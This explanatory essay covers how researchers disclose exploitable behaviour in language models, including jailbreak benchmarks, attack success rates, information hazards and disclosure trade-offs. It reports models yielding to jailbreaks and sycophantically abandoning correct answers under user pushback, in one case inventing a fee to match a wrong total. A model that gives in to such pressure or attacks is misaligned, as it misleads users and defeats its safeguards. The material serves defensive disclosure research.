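# Publishing Research on Exploitable Behaviour in Language Models: What to Report, What to Withhold, and How to Protect Those Who Read the Material

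## What a behavioural vulnerability is and why reporting one is difficult

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce a likely continuation of the text they receive. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers train these models further to be helpful and to decline some requests, but the training is imperfect, and researchers keep finding inputs that make a model encourage something dangerous or abandon a correct answer. Whoever finds such a weakness has to decide how much to publish. A full account lets other people check the result and work on a fix, but it may also teach someone how to cause the harm.

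A behavioural vulnerability is a model's tendency to behave harmfully in response to some inputs, whether someone triggers it on purpose or by accident. It helps to separate the phenomenon, which is what the model does, how often and under what broad conditions, from the method, which is the procedure or wording that reliably triggers the behaviour. Readers learn about both through artefacts, meaning any material a study produces, such as prompts (the text someone types to the model), transcripts, code, labels and scores. Many artefacts are dual-use, meaning they can help people prevent a harm or cause it.

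A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to produce what its safeguards would normally refuse. A behavioural vulnerability need not involve such a deliberate attempt. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, uses the word "flaw" in a similarly broad way, covering problems with or without malicious intent and with or without harm so far.

Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model produces the forbidden behaviour, as judged by a stated rule. The results depend on how replies are judged and how the model is run. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used one language model to grade the replies of others. When one of the two researchers regraded 200 replies by hand, the verdicts matched 81% of the time. Running a model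 with less precise arithmetic changed roughly one label in ten.

### How it differs from a software flaw

A typical software flaw is in a specific part of the code. In a buffer overflow, for instance, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which an attacker can exploit. A programmer can find the faulty lines, correct them and confirm that the attack no longer works. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain why little of this applies to machine learning. A repair may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Nor can people clearly distinguish a model that someone has exploited from one that has made an ordinary mistake, because everybody expects models to make mistakes.

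A behavioural vulnerability usually appears with some probability rather than every time, because chat systems usually choose each word partly at random. The same question can get a good answer nine times and a bad one the tenth. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a model that abandons a correct answer in 20% of its replies will still keep it in its most likely reply, so a test that checks only that reply gives a rate of 0%. They sampled twenty replies per question instead. Someone who wants the bad answer is also more likely to get it by asking repeatedly. If each independent attempt produces a behaviour with probability p, at least one of n attempts produces it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, fifty attempts give about a 92% chance.

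The same behaviour often appears in several developers' models. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether ten models go along with false mathematical claims and found that all of them did to some degree, including systems from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The rates can differ widely. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of visual and physical reasoning in ten models, Grok 4.6 gave way on 2.31% of challenges at the first question in a series and 26.36% at the fifth, while four other models were close to their ceiling from the first question. Longpre and colleagues call problems that affect many systems at once "universal flaws", and note that the finder has to notify each company separately. Some affected systems may be open-weight models, whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine their output) anyone can download, and their developers cannot repair the copies already in use.

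Repairs may not last either. Cattell and colleagues warn that a problem solved in one version can come back in a later one, and recommend that vendors keep the evidence and retest. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3, a small open model, after successive stages of its training, and measured how often it dropped correct answers to maths and medical questions when a user objected. The rate was 65.9% after the first stage, 24.5% after the middle one, 53.4% after training on example conversations and 42.6% in the final version. These were ordinary training steps, not attempts at a fix, so they are weak evidence about repairs. Still, a developer who had measured only the middle stage would have thought the problem much smaller than it was in the final version.

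The last difference is that an ordinary user can trigger this kind of retraction just by expressing doubt, whereas exploiting a buffer overflow generally takes an attacker. Aamir and Bin Adil observe that the user who doubts a correct answer is also the one least equipped to notice that the retraction is wrong. Yang and colleagues cite press reports and lawsuits that link over-agreeable chatbots to reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. These sources do not establish how often such harm occurs or what the model contributed. They are still a reason to warn people who may encounter the behaviour by accident, whether or not the method is published.

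### The norm and where it came from

Software security has had about thirty years to develop its own way of reporting vulnerabilities. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Cattell and colleagues describe how the practice spread into standards and regulation, including a requirement that US civilian federal agencies have a disclosure policy.

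AI developers said early on that models needed an equivalent. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, called for a process through which developers could tell one another about significant risks and their mitigations. It cited the White House commitments on AI, mentioned a pilot with other labs, and conceded that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like. Cattell and colleagues later proposed a process that would also cover outside reporters, with an independent panel to settle disputes over whether a reported behaviour counts as a flaw.

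Coordinated disclosure in software mostly governs when details are published. Once users have installed a patch, researchers can publish the details at limited risk. A model may never receive a patch in that sense, and then waiting does not by itself make the details safe to publish. Researchers therefore need a second rule, about what to publish. They should include what is needed to measure and mitigate the vulnerability, and withhold what is needed only to exploit it. They usually take this to mean describing the phenomenon and withholding the method.

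### One example at five levels of detail

How well the norm works depends on whether a finding divides neatly into those two parts. In a harmless example, a user asks a model for 18 − 12 and gets 6. The user insists several times that the answer is 5, and the model eventually agrees. This is an example of what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They have published work on it at every level of detail.

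The least a researcher can publish is that the behaviour exists. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported an early version of it, using about 2,500 false addition statements. Nearly all the models tested rejected these statements almost every time, but models that had rejected a statement would agree with it once the prompt added that the user believed it.

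The second level adds a rate. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 4–11% of cases after a neutral "Are you sure?" and in 15–34% when the user asserted something false. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same neutral question flipped an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven classification tasks. The tasks and models differ, so the lower rates don't show that models have improved. A reader also can't infer the rate from a model's general competence. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four models on 200 reasoning and maths questions and found differences in stability that first-attempt accuracy did not explain.

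The third kind of information is the broad conditions that affect the behaviour, such as the user's persistence, the choice of model and what the user says. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that stating a wrong opinion over several rounds produced higher rates of sycophantic agreement than stating it once, in all three models. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini held its side of a debate for an average of 4.97 turns out of five. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the act of disagreeing from the answer a user proposes, and found that short factual answers mostly follow the proposed answer. Disagreement without a proposed answer could still unsettle a correct answer, but it rarely corrected a wrong one. In a similar comparison, Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer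 raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by between 14.1 and 49.5 percentage points. These findings describe the phenomenon, but someone could also use them to make a model more likely to accept a particular answer, by naming that answer.

At the fourth level, a paper prints sample exchanges. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) explains its labels with the problem 18 − 12. When the model replies 6, the label is correct disagreement if the user believes the answer is 5 and genuine agreement if the user believes it is 6. Without such samples, a reader could not tell whether the count of "agreements" included users who were right. Transcripts can also show how a failure unfolds. In one from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-5.1 adds up a shopping bill correctly, then invents a bag fee to reach the user's wrong total of 19. A developer who knew only the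 failure rate might have needlessly tried to improve the model's arithmetic.

The fifth level is a tool that produces the behaviour on demand. *Who Flips?* (2026) comes with MAXFLIP, a set of especially effective counter-arguments pooled from several models. Models abandon their answers more often when given these than when given counter-arguments they wrote themselves. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released *Bloom*, a more general tool that generates scenarios for a behaviour the researcher names and measures how often and how severely it appears. Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri, its broader testing tool, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

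The table shows what three readers get from each level. The misuser here wants a bookkeeping assistant to approve a false total.

| What the paper gives | Developer | Another researcher | Misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour exists | A reason to test its own model | A question to study | The idea of trying |
| Its rate | A sense of urgency, and a baseline for judging a repair | A figure to compare with other models | An estimate of how many attempts it will take |
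| The broad conditions | Situations to test first | Hypotheses about the cause | A shorter search for wording that works |
| Sample exchanges | Cases to diagnose and train against | A check on the labels | Wording to copy and vary |
| A tool that produces it | A test to run on every new version | Close replication, also on other models | False approvals in quantity, with little skill |

### Why the two sets overlap

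The norm is easy to apply to the first two rows, because the developer and the researcher gain a good deal and the misuser gains little that they couldn't find in an afternoon of trial and error. In the rows further down, all three gain more from the same material.

Reporting is difficult partly because a measurement can depend heavily on the exact wording of the prompts. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations about 760,000 times across eleven models and compared each conversation containing an objection with an otherwise identical one without it. On moral judgements, the models' ranking under objections that asserted the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to their ranking under objections that only disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the comparison conversation when the objection was a fairly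 confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when it was a hedged dispute. If a paper reported "the model gives in to pushback" with a single percentage and withheld the objections, a second team could not reproduce the figure or know what it referred to.

The same difficulty arises in mitigation. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use to the vendor, who expects some misses. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easily repeated way round the filter, but spammers would pay for the same information. MAXFLIP is a milder example. Its makers built it for evaluation, but a file of the arguments most likely to make a model abandon correct answers is useful both for testing models and for attacking them.

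Little of the material is therefore needed only for exploitation. One plausible example is extra work to make an input succeed more reliably against a particular live product, after the researcher has already established how often it works. Most of the rest is dual-use. The norm is easier to apply if researchers ask who needs each item as well as what it is for. A developer may need every transcript, while a member of the public needs only to know that repeated objections can make the model drop a correct answer. The researcher can therefore send the transcripts to the developer privately.

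When the user is pressing the model about a sum, little of this matters, and researchers publish everything. The five levels would look much the same if the user were pressing the model to agree that a dangerous dose of a medicine was safe, or that life was not worth living (a subject on which guidelines for reporting suicide add further limits). But the developer would need the sample exchanges more urgently, and misjudging who else would read them could lead to a death.

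## How researchers weigh the benefit and harm of publishing

Scientists in other fields faced this problem long before chatbots. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes it in general terms, defining an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, aimed to catalogue such risks but did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so the paper is more useful for noticing a danger than for deciding what to do about it.

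### Kinds of dangerous information

Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by the form the information takes. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, are a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details, because a capable person can work those out. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has to search through countless methods for a good one, and a publication that singles out the most effective method shortens that search.

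All of these hazards can occur in research on language models. A report that models give in to repeated objections is at most a mild idea hazard. A file of the most effective objections is a data hazard. A paper that ranks well-known jailbreaks by success rate is an attention hazard, even if it contains no new method, because a misuser can learn from it where to start.

Bostrom's other categories are less obvious. A template hazard comes from something people imitate, such as a bad role model. A signalling hazard comes from what people reveal about themselves by communicating. For example, able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, because working on it would damage their reputations. An evocation hazard arises when a vivid account sets off a state of mind that a dry account of the same facts would not. This matters most in writing about suicide, where the reader may be at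 risk.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Researchers who announce that they left out a prompt because it works too well likewise tell misusers that there is something to look for. Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

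### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) took up a question Bostrom had left aside, how to weigh the benefit of publishing against the harm. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced that it would not immediately release the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, objecting that malicious people would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the model to study it. To judge whether those arguments hold for AI, Shevlane and Dafoe compared how much a publication adds to attackers' abilities with how much it adds to defenders'.

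Weighing the benefit and harm of publishing depends first on whether attackers would discover the exploitable behaviour anyway or learn of it from one another. If they would, publication adds little to the threat. Likewise, a warning is redundant if the developer already knows of the problem, and large technology companies employ many researchers who may well have found it themselves.

The balance of benefit and harm also depends on who can use the knowledge. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Where that zone lies depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight helps experts, who can then write the code themselves, so releasing ready-made code mainly helps people with little skill. A working prompt is an extreme case, since anyone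 who can copy and paste can use it.

Finally, a fix has to exist and reach the systems that need it. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, and automatic updates then distribute it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, one building at a time.

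They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. But their main examples were of AI deceiving people. In one, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no company can patch. A behavioural vulnerability is a weakness in the model itself, so their pessimism applies only in part. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, as the owner of a website can. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because other people run their own copies.

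### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Researchers who accept this analysis still need to know who should do the weighing, and when. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) gives six recommendations, two for each of three groups. (The Partnership is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups.)

Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including what the work contributes, why they did it, what its consequences might be and how much computing power it took. They should also make discussing those consequences a normal part of research. Research leaders, such as laboratory heads and managers, should review the consequences earlier, while a project can still change, and should praise people who point out harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider in peer review how seriously authors have considered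 the consequences of their work. They should also set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, to decide whether a risky paper needs redaction, delay or restricted access.

Partnership on AI also advises researchers to focus on the capability their own work adds, and to cite earlier papers for risks that the whole field shares. The same approach is sensible when deciding how much detail to publish.

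### The decision as a comparison of marginal effects

A marginal effect is the difference that one more step makes. Suppose a paper brings 100 units of benefit and its appendix adds 5 more but causes 40 units of harm. The paper still does more good than harm with the appendix, but it would do better without it. The researcher should therefore judge each added level of detail separately, and publish it only if

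F + V > S × m

where

- F is the harm prevented by fixes that the added detail makes possible, including harm to people who would have met the behaviour by accident. It excludes fixes that a private report to the developer would have produced anyway.
- V is the value of letting other researchers verify the result and build on it.
- S is the severity, meaning the harm done if misuse occurs.
- m is the added probability of misuse, meaning the increase that results from publishing this level of detail.

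F, V and S have to be in the same units. Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions suggest a way to estimate m:

m = (1 − q) × a × e

Here q is the probability that would-be misusers would get the detail without the publication. Given that they would not, a is the probability that at least one of them reads the detail, can use it and tries to. The last factor, e, is the probability that the system they try it on has not yet been fixed.

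Take again the bookkeeping assistant that can be talked into approving a false total. The researchers have published the rate and the broad conditions, and are deciding whether to print exchanges that worked. **All the numbers in the table are invented.**

| | Repairable flaw, after the repair | Same flaw in an open-weight model | Flaw already widely known, not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, gain in fixes | 6 | 6 | 1 |
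| V, gain in verification | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| S, severity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| q, misusers would have it anyway | 20% | 20% | 98% |
| a, someone can and does try it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| e, the system is still unrepaired | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| m, added probability of misuse | 0.8% | 7.2% | 0.18% |
| Benefit, F + V | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected harm, S × m | 8 | 72 | 1.8 |
| Print the exchanges? | Yes | No | Yes |

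Only e differs between the repaired model and the open-weight one. On the day the researchers discover the flaw, e might be 90% for both, and printing the exchanges would be a mistake in either case. The argument for coordinated disclosure is that the developer's repair then brings e below 12.5%, the point at which benefit and harm are equal. Waiting helps much less with the open-weight model, where e stays high. F would probably be lower for the open-weight model, but the table keeps it at 6 to isolate the effect of e.

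Researchers who withhold the exchanges can still publish other findings. If publishing the open-weight model's failure rate had the same benefit of 10 but an a of only 0.5%, the expected harm would be 3.6, and the researchers should publish the rate. A tool that generates such exchanges automatically might raise a by a further 20 percentage points in the repaired case. That would add 16 units of expected harm, so the tool would need to bring more than 16 units of benefit. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly distinguishes documenting a weakness from materially reducing the effort needed to exploit it.

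Greater severity increases both the expected harm of publishing and F, because F is an amount of harm prevented. If misuse of the repaired model were ten times as harmful, F would be 60 and the expected harm 80. V would still be 4, so the researchers should now withhold the exchanges. They had published before only because the value of verification made up the difference between F and the expected harm. If F alone were larger than S × m, greater severity would strengthen the case for publishing.

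### When the flaw is already known

For the widely known flaw, printing the exchanges is worthwhile only if q is above about 94%. An attention hazard could bring q below that threshold. Misusers may already have access to a hundred methods without knowing which one works. If the paper identifies the best one, the relevant q is the probability that they would have known which was best anyway. If q is 90%, the expected harm is 9, which exceeds the benefit of 5.

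Researchers rely on this kind of argument. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares a type of jailbreak with coercive control, a pattern of domination in some abusive relationships, and names a particular jailbreak and its creator. According to its ethics statement, the paper was more likely to help security researchers than to spread the technique, because jailbreaks circulate freely among people who make them but are little studied elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe would take that circulation into account, because the people sharing jailbreaks are potential attackers.

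Shevlane and Dafoe would not count publication by other researchers as a reason to think publishing is harmless. If ten teams find the same flaw, each can say that its paper does no harm because the other nine will publish anyway, but the others are likely to publish only because every team reasons this way. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. They apply this to existing papers as well as future ones, which seems too strict, since no decision made now can recall an old paper. Still, many small additions to what is already published can amount to a large one, and a researcher who looks only at the latest addition may miss this.

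*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well models' safeguards hold up over several rounds of conversation, describes the general approaches that succeeded, which earlier work had already documented. It omits the exact prompts because they could help misusers without a matching benefit to research, but other researchers can ask for them. This policy is close to the marginal rule. The author also notified none of the developers, because the class of weakness was well known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability. The argument is less convincing here, since a developer may know the general approach without knowing which wording currently works on its model, and a private message would not help misusers.

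### Objections to the rule

**The probabilities are guesses.** Researchers rarely know q or a, although there is some evidence on how easily people rediscover or reconstruct withheld methods. A formula can make guesses look like measurements, and the Partnership on AI warns that its own recommendations could create a false sense of security. Researchers should therefore work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the answer. For the open-weight model, the answer is fairly secure, because a would have to fall from 10% to below 1.4% before the researchers should print the exchanges. For the repaired model, they should withhold the exchanges if a is above 12.5%, and their guess could easily be wrong by enough to change the answer. Since they don't really know in this case, they should get a second opinion or give the exchanges only to people they have vetted.

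**Researchers gain from publishing.** A paper with striking examples gets more attention, and whoever fills in the table may prefer a low value for a. Bostrom expected scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields, and suggested bringing in outsiders. But some incentives favour secrecy. Partnership on AI, in its guidance on release strategies, mentions excessive caution and the wish to keep an advantage over competitors, and warns that a company may describe protecting its intellectual property as acting responsibly. Developers also have an interest in keeping embarrassing failures private.

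Researchers can leave their own career benefits out of V and ask someone with no stake in the paper to estimate the other inputs. The Partnership on AI advises reviewers not to judge a paper's danger solely by the risks its authors disclose, because authors would then have a reason to hide the worst ones. Conferences have also begun to write their own ethics rules.

**Benefits and harms fall on different people.** In the bookkeeping example, the researchers and developers get most of the benefit, and small businesses with falsified accounts bear the loss. The formula adds these together as if they fell on one person. Publication may let the businesses protect themselves if they have a good way to solve the problem. Without one, Shevlane and Dafoe point out, leaving users to decide is hardly empowering. A business can check totals by hand once it knows that the assistant is unreliable, and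 it doesn't need the successful exchanges to do so.

A better reply is to consult the people who would bear the harm, as the Partnership on AI recommends, and to give their losses extra weight. If losses to outsiders counted 1.5 times as much, the expected harm in the repaired case would be 12, against a benefit of at least 10, depending on how much of it went to outsiders. Researchers may disagree about the right weight, but they should at least notice when their decision whether to publish depends on it.

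### When several researchers decide separately

Several teams may discover the same behaviour at about the same time. If each team decides alone whether to publish, the finding becomes public as soon as one of them does.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this leads to too much publication even if everyone means well. In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action, and each acts if their estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error. If the true value is negative and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it positive, the probability that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for repeated attempts on a language model.

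Suppose that publication would do net harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors in researchers' estimates, roughly the size of a typical mistake. A single researcher would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. With four researchers, the probability that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%. This can happen even if none of them is careless or selfish, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the finding is published, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high.

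The reverse happens when every co-author can veto publication, because the decision then follows the most pessimistic estimate. Requiring everyone to agree would therefore lead to too little being published instead of too much.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people involved share their information and reasoning. This is difficult when the information is itself dangerous, or when the researchers don't know about one another. A developer that has received private reports from several teams could put them in touch.

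Researchers who cannot talk to one another can still be more cautious. Each should ask what the finding is probably worth if everyone else who has it decided not to publish. In one version of the model, where true values vary as much as the errors do, two researchers should each publish only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and four only if it is above 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real finding, but a slightly favourable estimate is still a poor reason to publish something that several others are probably holding back.

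Researchers can also agree to follow a common rule. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A researcher can still believe that publication would be beneficial while accepting a decision against it. The 2013 version gives the example of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for potential misuse after the publication of two studies that some people thought could help with bioweapons.

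*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, disputes that unilateral action is a problem. It lists people who did good by acting against the prevailing view, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues admitting that universal conformity might not have been beneficial overall in the past. A commenter adds that the model behind the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. That is a serious limitation when one of the parties is a company that would prefer to keep its product's failures secret. Researchers have good reason to listen to a developer's view of the danger, but less reason to let the developer make the final decision.

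Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often correct for it. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch such problems. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and thinks future AI will combine all three. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the developer can repair it after an ill-judged publication, which is something like a later stage. An open-weight model has no such stage, so a researcher who finds a serious flaw in one has the most reason to consult others before publishing the method.

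## Which parts of a study are released and which are withheld

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, measures how much more often eight open-weight models give unsafe replies when someone uses a known jailbreak on them. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.) MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs standard tests of AI systems, gave reasons for releasing or withholding nearly every artefact, which few makers of benchmarks do.

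### What the benchmark measures

The testers started with 264 plain harmful requests, called seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven categories of harm. The categories include defamation, hate, violent crime, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons (those that can kill large numbers of people). The testers sent every seed prompt to every model, then rewrote the prompts using jailbreaks others had already described and sent those too.

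A group of language models then scored each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures how far the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other measures how much it would help someone carry it out. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, even if it condemns a crime before explaining how to commit it. For privacy and sexual content, only the second scale applies.

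The main result is the Resilience Gap:

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of replies that the judges rated safe. Across all models and categories, the NVR was 88.92% for the plain seeds, which are the baseline, and 81.35% for the jailbroken ones, a difference of 7.57 percentage points.

The gap measures how much the share of unsafe replies changes under attack, so it can mislead anyone who doesn't also look at the baseline. For violent crime, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, a gap of 15.11 points. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%, a gap of −2.64 points, but the share under attack was still slightly higher than for violent crime. A model can also get a small gap by failing to understand the rewritten request, or by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. Three of the larger models had negative gaps, and MLCommons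 could not tell why.

### What each artefact is good for

The table lists the main artefacts of a study like this one and what MLCommons did with each.

| Artefact | What a reader can check with it | What a misuser gains | Did MLCommons publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rates | How large the problem is | A rough idea of the chance of success | Yes |
| Broad categories of harm and attack | What the test covered and missed | A hint about what to try first | Yes, with results pooled across models |
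| Scoring rules | What "unsafe" means | Very little | Yes |
| The judge's error rates | How far to trust the other figures | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Sample exchanges | Whether the labels are right | Wording to copy | No |
| Full prompts | Whether the results hold when someone else runs the test | A ready-made set of attacks | No |
| Code | Whether the procedure matches its description | Attacks in quantity, if the code writes them | No |
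| Results for each named model | Which product is safer | Which model to choose | Overall grades and gaps only |

An overall rate is of little use to someone planning misuse, but it can also hide what an honest reader wants to know. The average gap across all eight models in the benchmark was 7.57 points, which describes neither the smaller nor the larger models well. The three smaller models averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero.

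Results by category are more useful to both developers and attackers. MLCommons (2026) had already released a classification of jailbreaks by how they work, and the new benchmark adds an average unsafe-response rate for most of the categories. The rates were 35.7% and 32.8% in the two most effective categories and between 12.0% and 14.9% in four others. A developer can use this ranking to decide what to train against first, but it could also draw attackers to the most effective categories, which makes it a mild case of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

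A list of the individual attacks would help a misuser, even though MLCommons invented none of them. The team tried each attack in several documented configurations and kept those that worked best on three trial models, so the list is a shortlist of effective jailbreaks with the best settings already chosen. Without it, a misuser would have to repeat that testing.

Scoring rules are worth publishing because researchers disagree about what a successful jailbreak is. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal, while others require the reply to contain something harmful and useful. MLCommons could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, and cites this disagreement as one reason.

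The judge's error rates are at least as important. When MLCommons compared its judge with human labels, the judge had passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. At that rate, it would give even a perfectly safe model an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%. The benchmark's overall unsafe rates are 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged safe replies much less often in the benchmark than in the human-labelled set. Perhaps the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Because the error rates differ between the two sets, readers can't use the published error rates to correct the published results. The human labels are also less reliable than they could be, because nine people labelled the first 40 replies but only one person labelled the other 819.

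Researchers can withhold the text of exchanges and still release the score of every reply. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of defending open-weight models against attempts to remove their safety training, does this. Readers can recompute its averages and confidence intervals and catch any arithmetic errors. But they can't tell whether a reply labelled "harmful" was in fact harmful, and the paper states that nobody can repeat its exact training runs from the public code alone.

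Researchers can divide code in a similar way. They can safely release a program that counts verdicts and draws graphs, because it doesn't help anyone misuse a model. A program that turns plain requests into jailbreaks can be more dangerous than the prompts themselves, because it also works on requests the researchers never thought of. MLCommons kept its attack code private for this kind of reason.

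### Results for each named model

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reported results without identifying the model behind each one. Version 1.0 names all eight models and gives each an overall grade and a Resilience Gap, which is much more useful to anyone choosing between them. It does not break down each model's results by category of harm or attack. Someone planning misuse could use such a breakdown to choose which model to download for a particular purpose.

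*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sets out two principles for deciding what to release. MLCommons treated every publication as irreversible, and it judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow rather than the typical harm. For each category, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, and whether the content has any lawful use. It also considered whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, and how sophisticated they are likely to be.

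When the evidence for a result is poor, a consortium has good reason to wait, because it can still publish the result next year but can't undo publication. The drawback is that people will choose models in the meantime without knowing how each one handles the harm that worries them most.

The worst-case principle is harder to apply consistently. The formula in the previous section multiplies severity by the added probability of misuse, and the worst-case principle largely sets that probability aside. This keeps researchers from relying on guessed probabilities. Taken literally, though, it would rule out publishing almost anything about weapons, because someone can always imagine a path from a small clue to a catastrophe. MLCommons still published the pooled figures for weapons, where unsafe replies rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. It must have considered marginal effects and judged that these figures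 add very little to anyone's ability to cause harm.

MLCommons gave weapons and child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny but reached different conclusions. The worst outcomes for weapons are catastrophic and hard to contain, and the main obstacle for most would-be attackers is a lack of specialised knowledge. A table showing which model supplies that knowledge most readily could remove this obstacle. For weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results.

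MLCommons expects to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation in future, even though this is the one category in which the content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that these results would be valuable to organisations that respond to such exploitation. MLCommons mentions no defenders who would use the same level of detail on weapons.

For now, MLCommons doesn't publish individual models' results for any of the eleven categories of harm. One of its member organisations had proposed that, because such sensitive results should be accurate, MLCommons should publish them only with margins of error. MLCommons agreed, but found that it couldn't yet meet this condition.

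Each model received only 24 plain requests in each category, so the measured rates are imprecise. If a model gives two unsafe replies out of 24, its measured rate is 8.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 27%. The testers sent many more jailbroken requests, but these were all versions of the same 24 seeds, so they add less information than the same number of independent requests would. The interval also leaves out the judge's mistakes, which MLCommons had no good way to include because the judge outputs only "violating" or "non-violating", without a confidence score.

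The same concern applies, less strongly, to what it did publish. With 264 plain requests for each model, sampling error alone is about four points either side of a baseline rate of 11%, so the 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B may mean very little. MLCommons warns readers not to treat its absolute rates as precise, but considers the judge stable enough for comparing models.

### How publishing a test can spoil it

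Withholding prompts can help prevent misuse, and it can also keep a safety test valid. If a developer trains a model on the test's published items, the model may learn to refuse those particular requests without getting any better at refusing similar ones. This would raise its score without making its users safer. Training on test items, which researchers call contamination, can happen by accident because developers collect training text from the web, and that text may include the test.

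The clearest recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined four public base models, meaning models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few items from an ability test and let it continue the text. Some models wrote out other items from the same test, with answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9%.

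The researchers propose an adjusted score that marks every leaked item as wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 30 of those 80 had leaked. Its adjusted score is 50. The model might have answered some of the 30 correctly without seeing them beforehand, so the adjusted score is more useful as a lower limit than as an estimate of ability.

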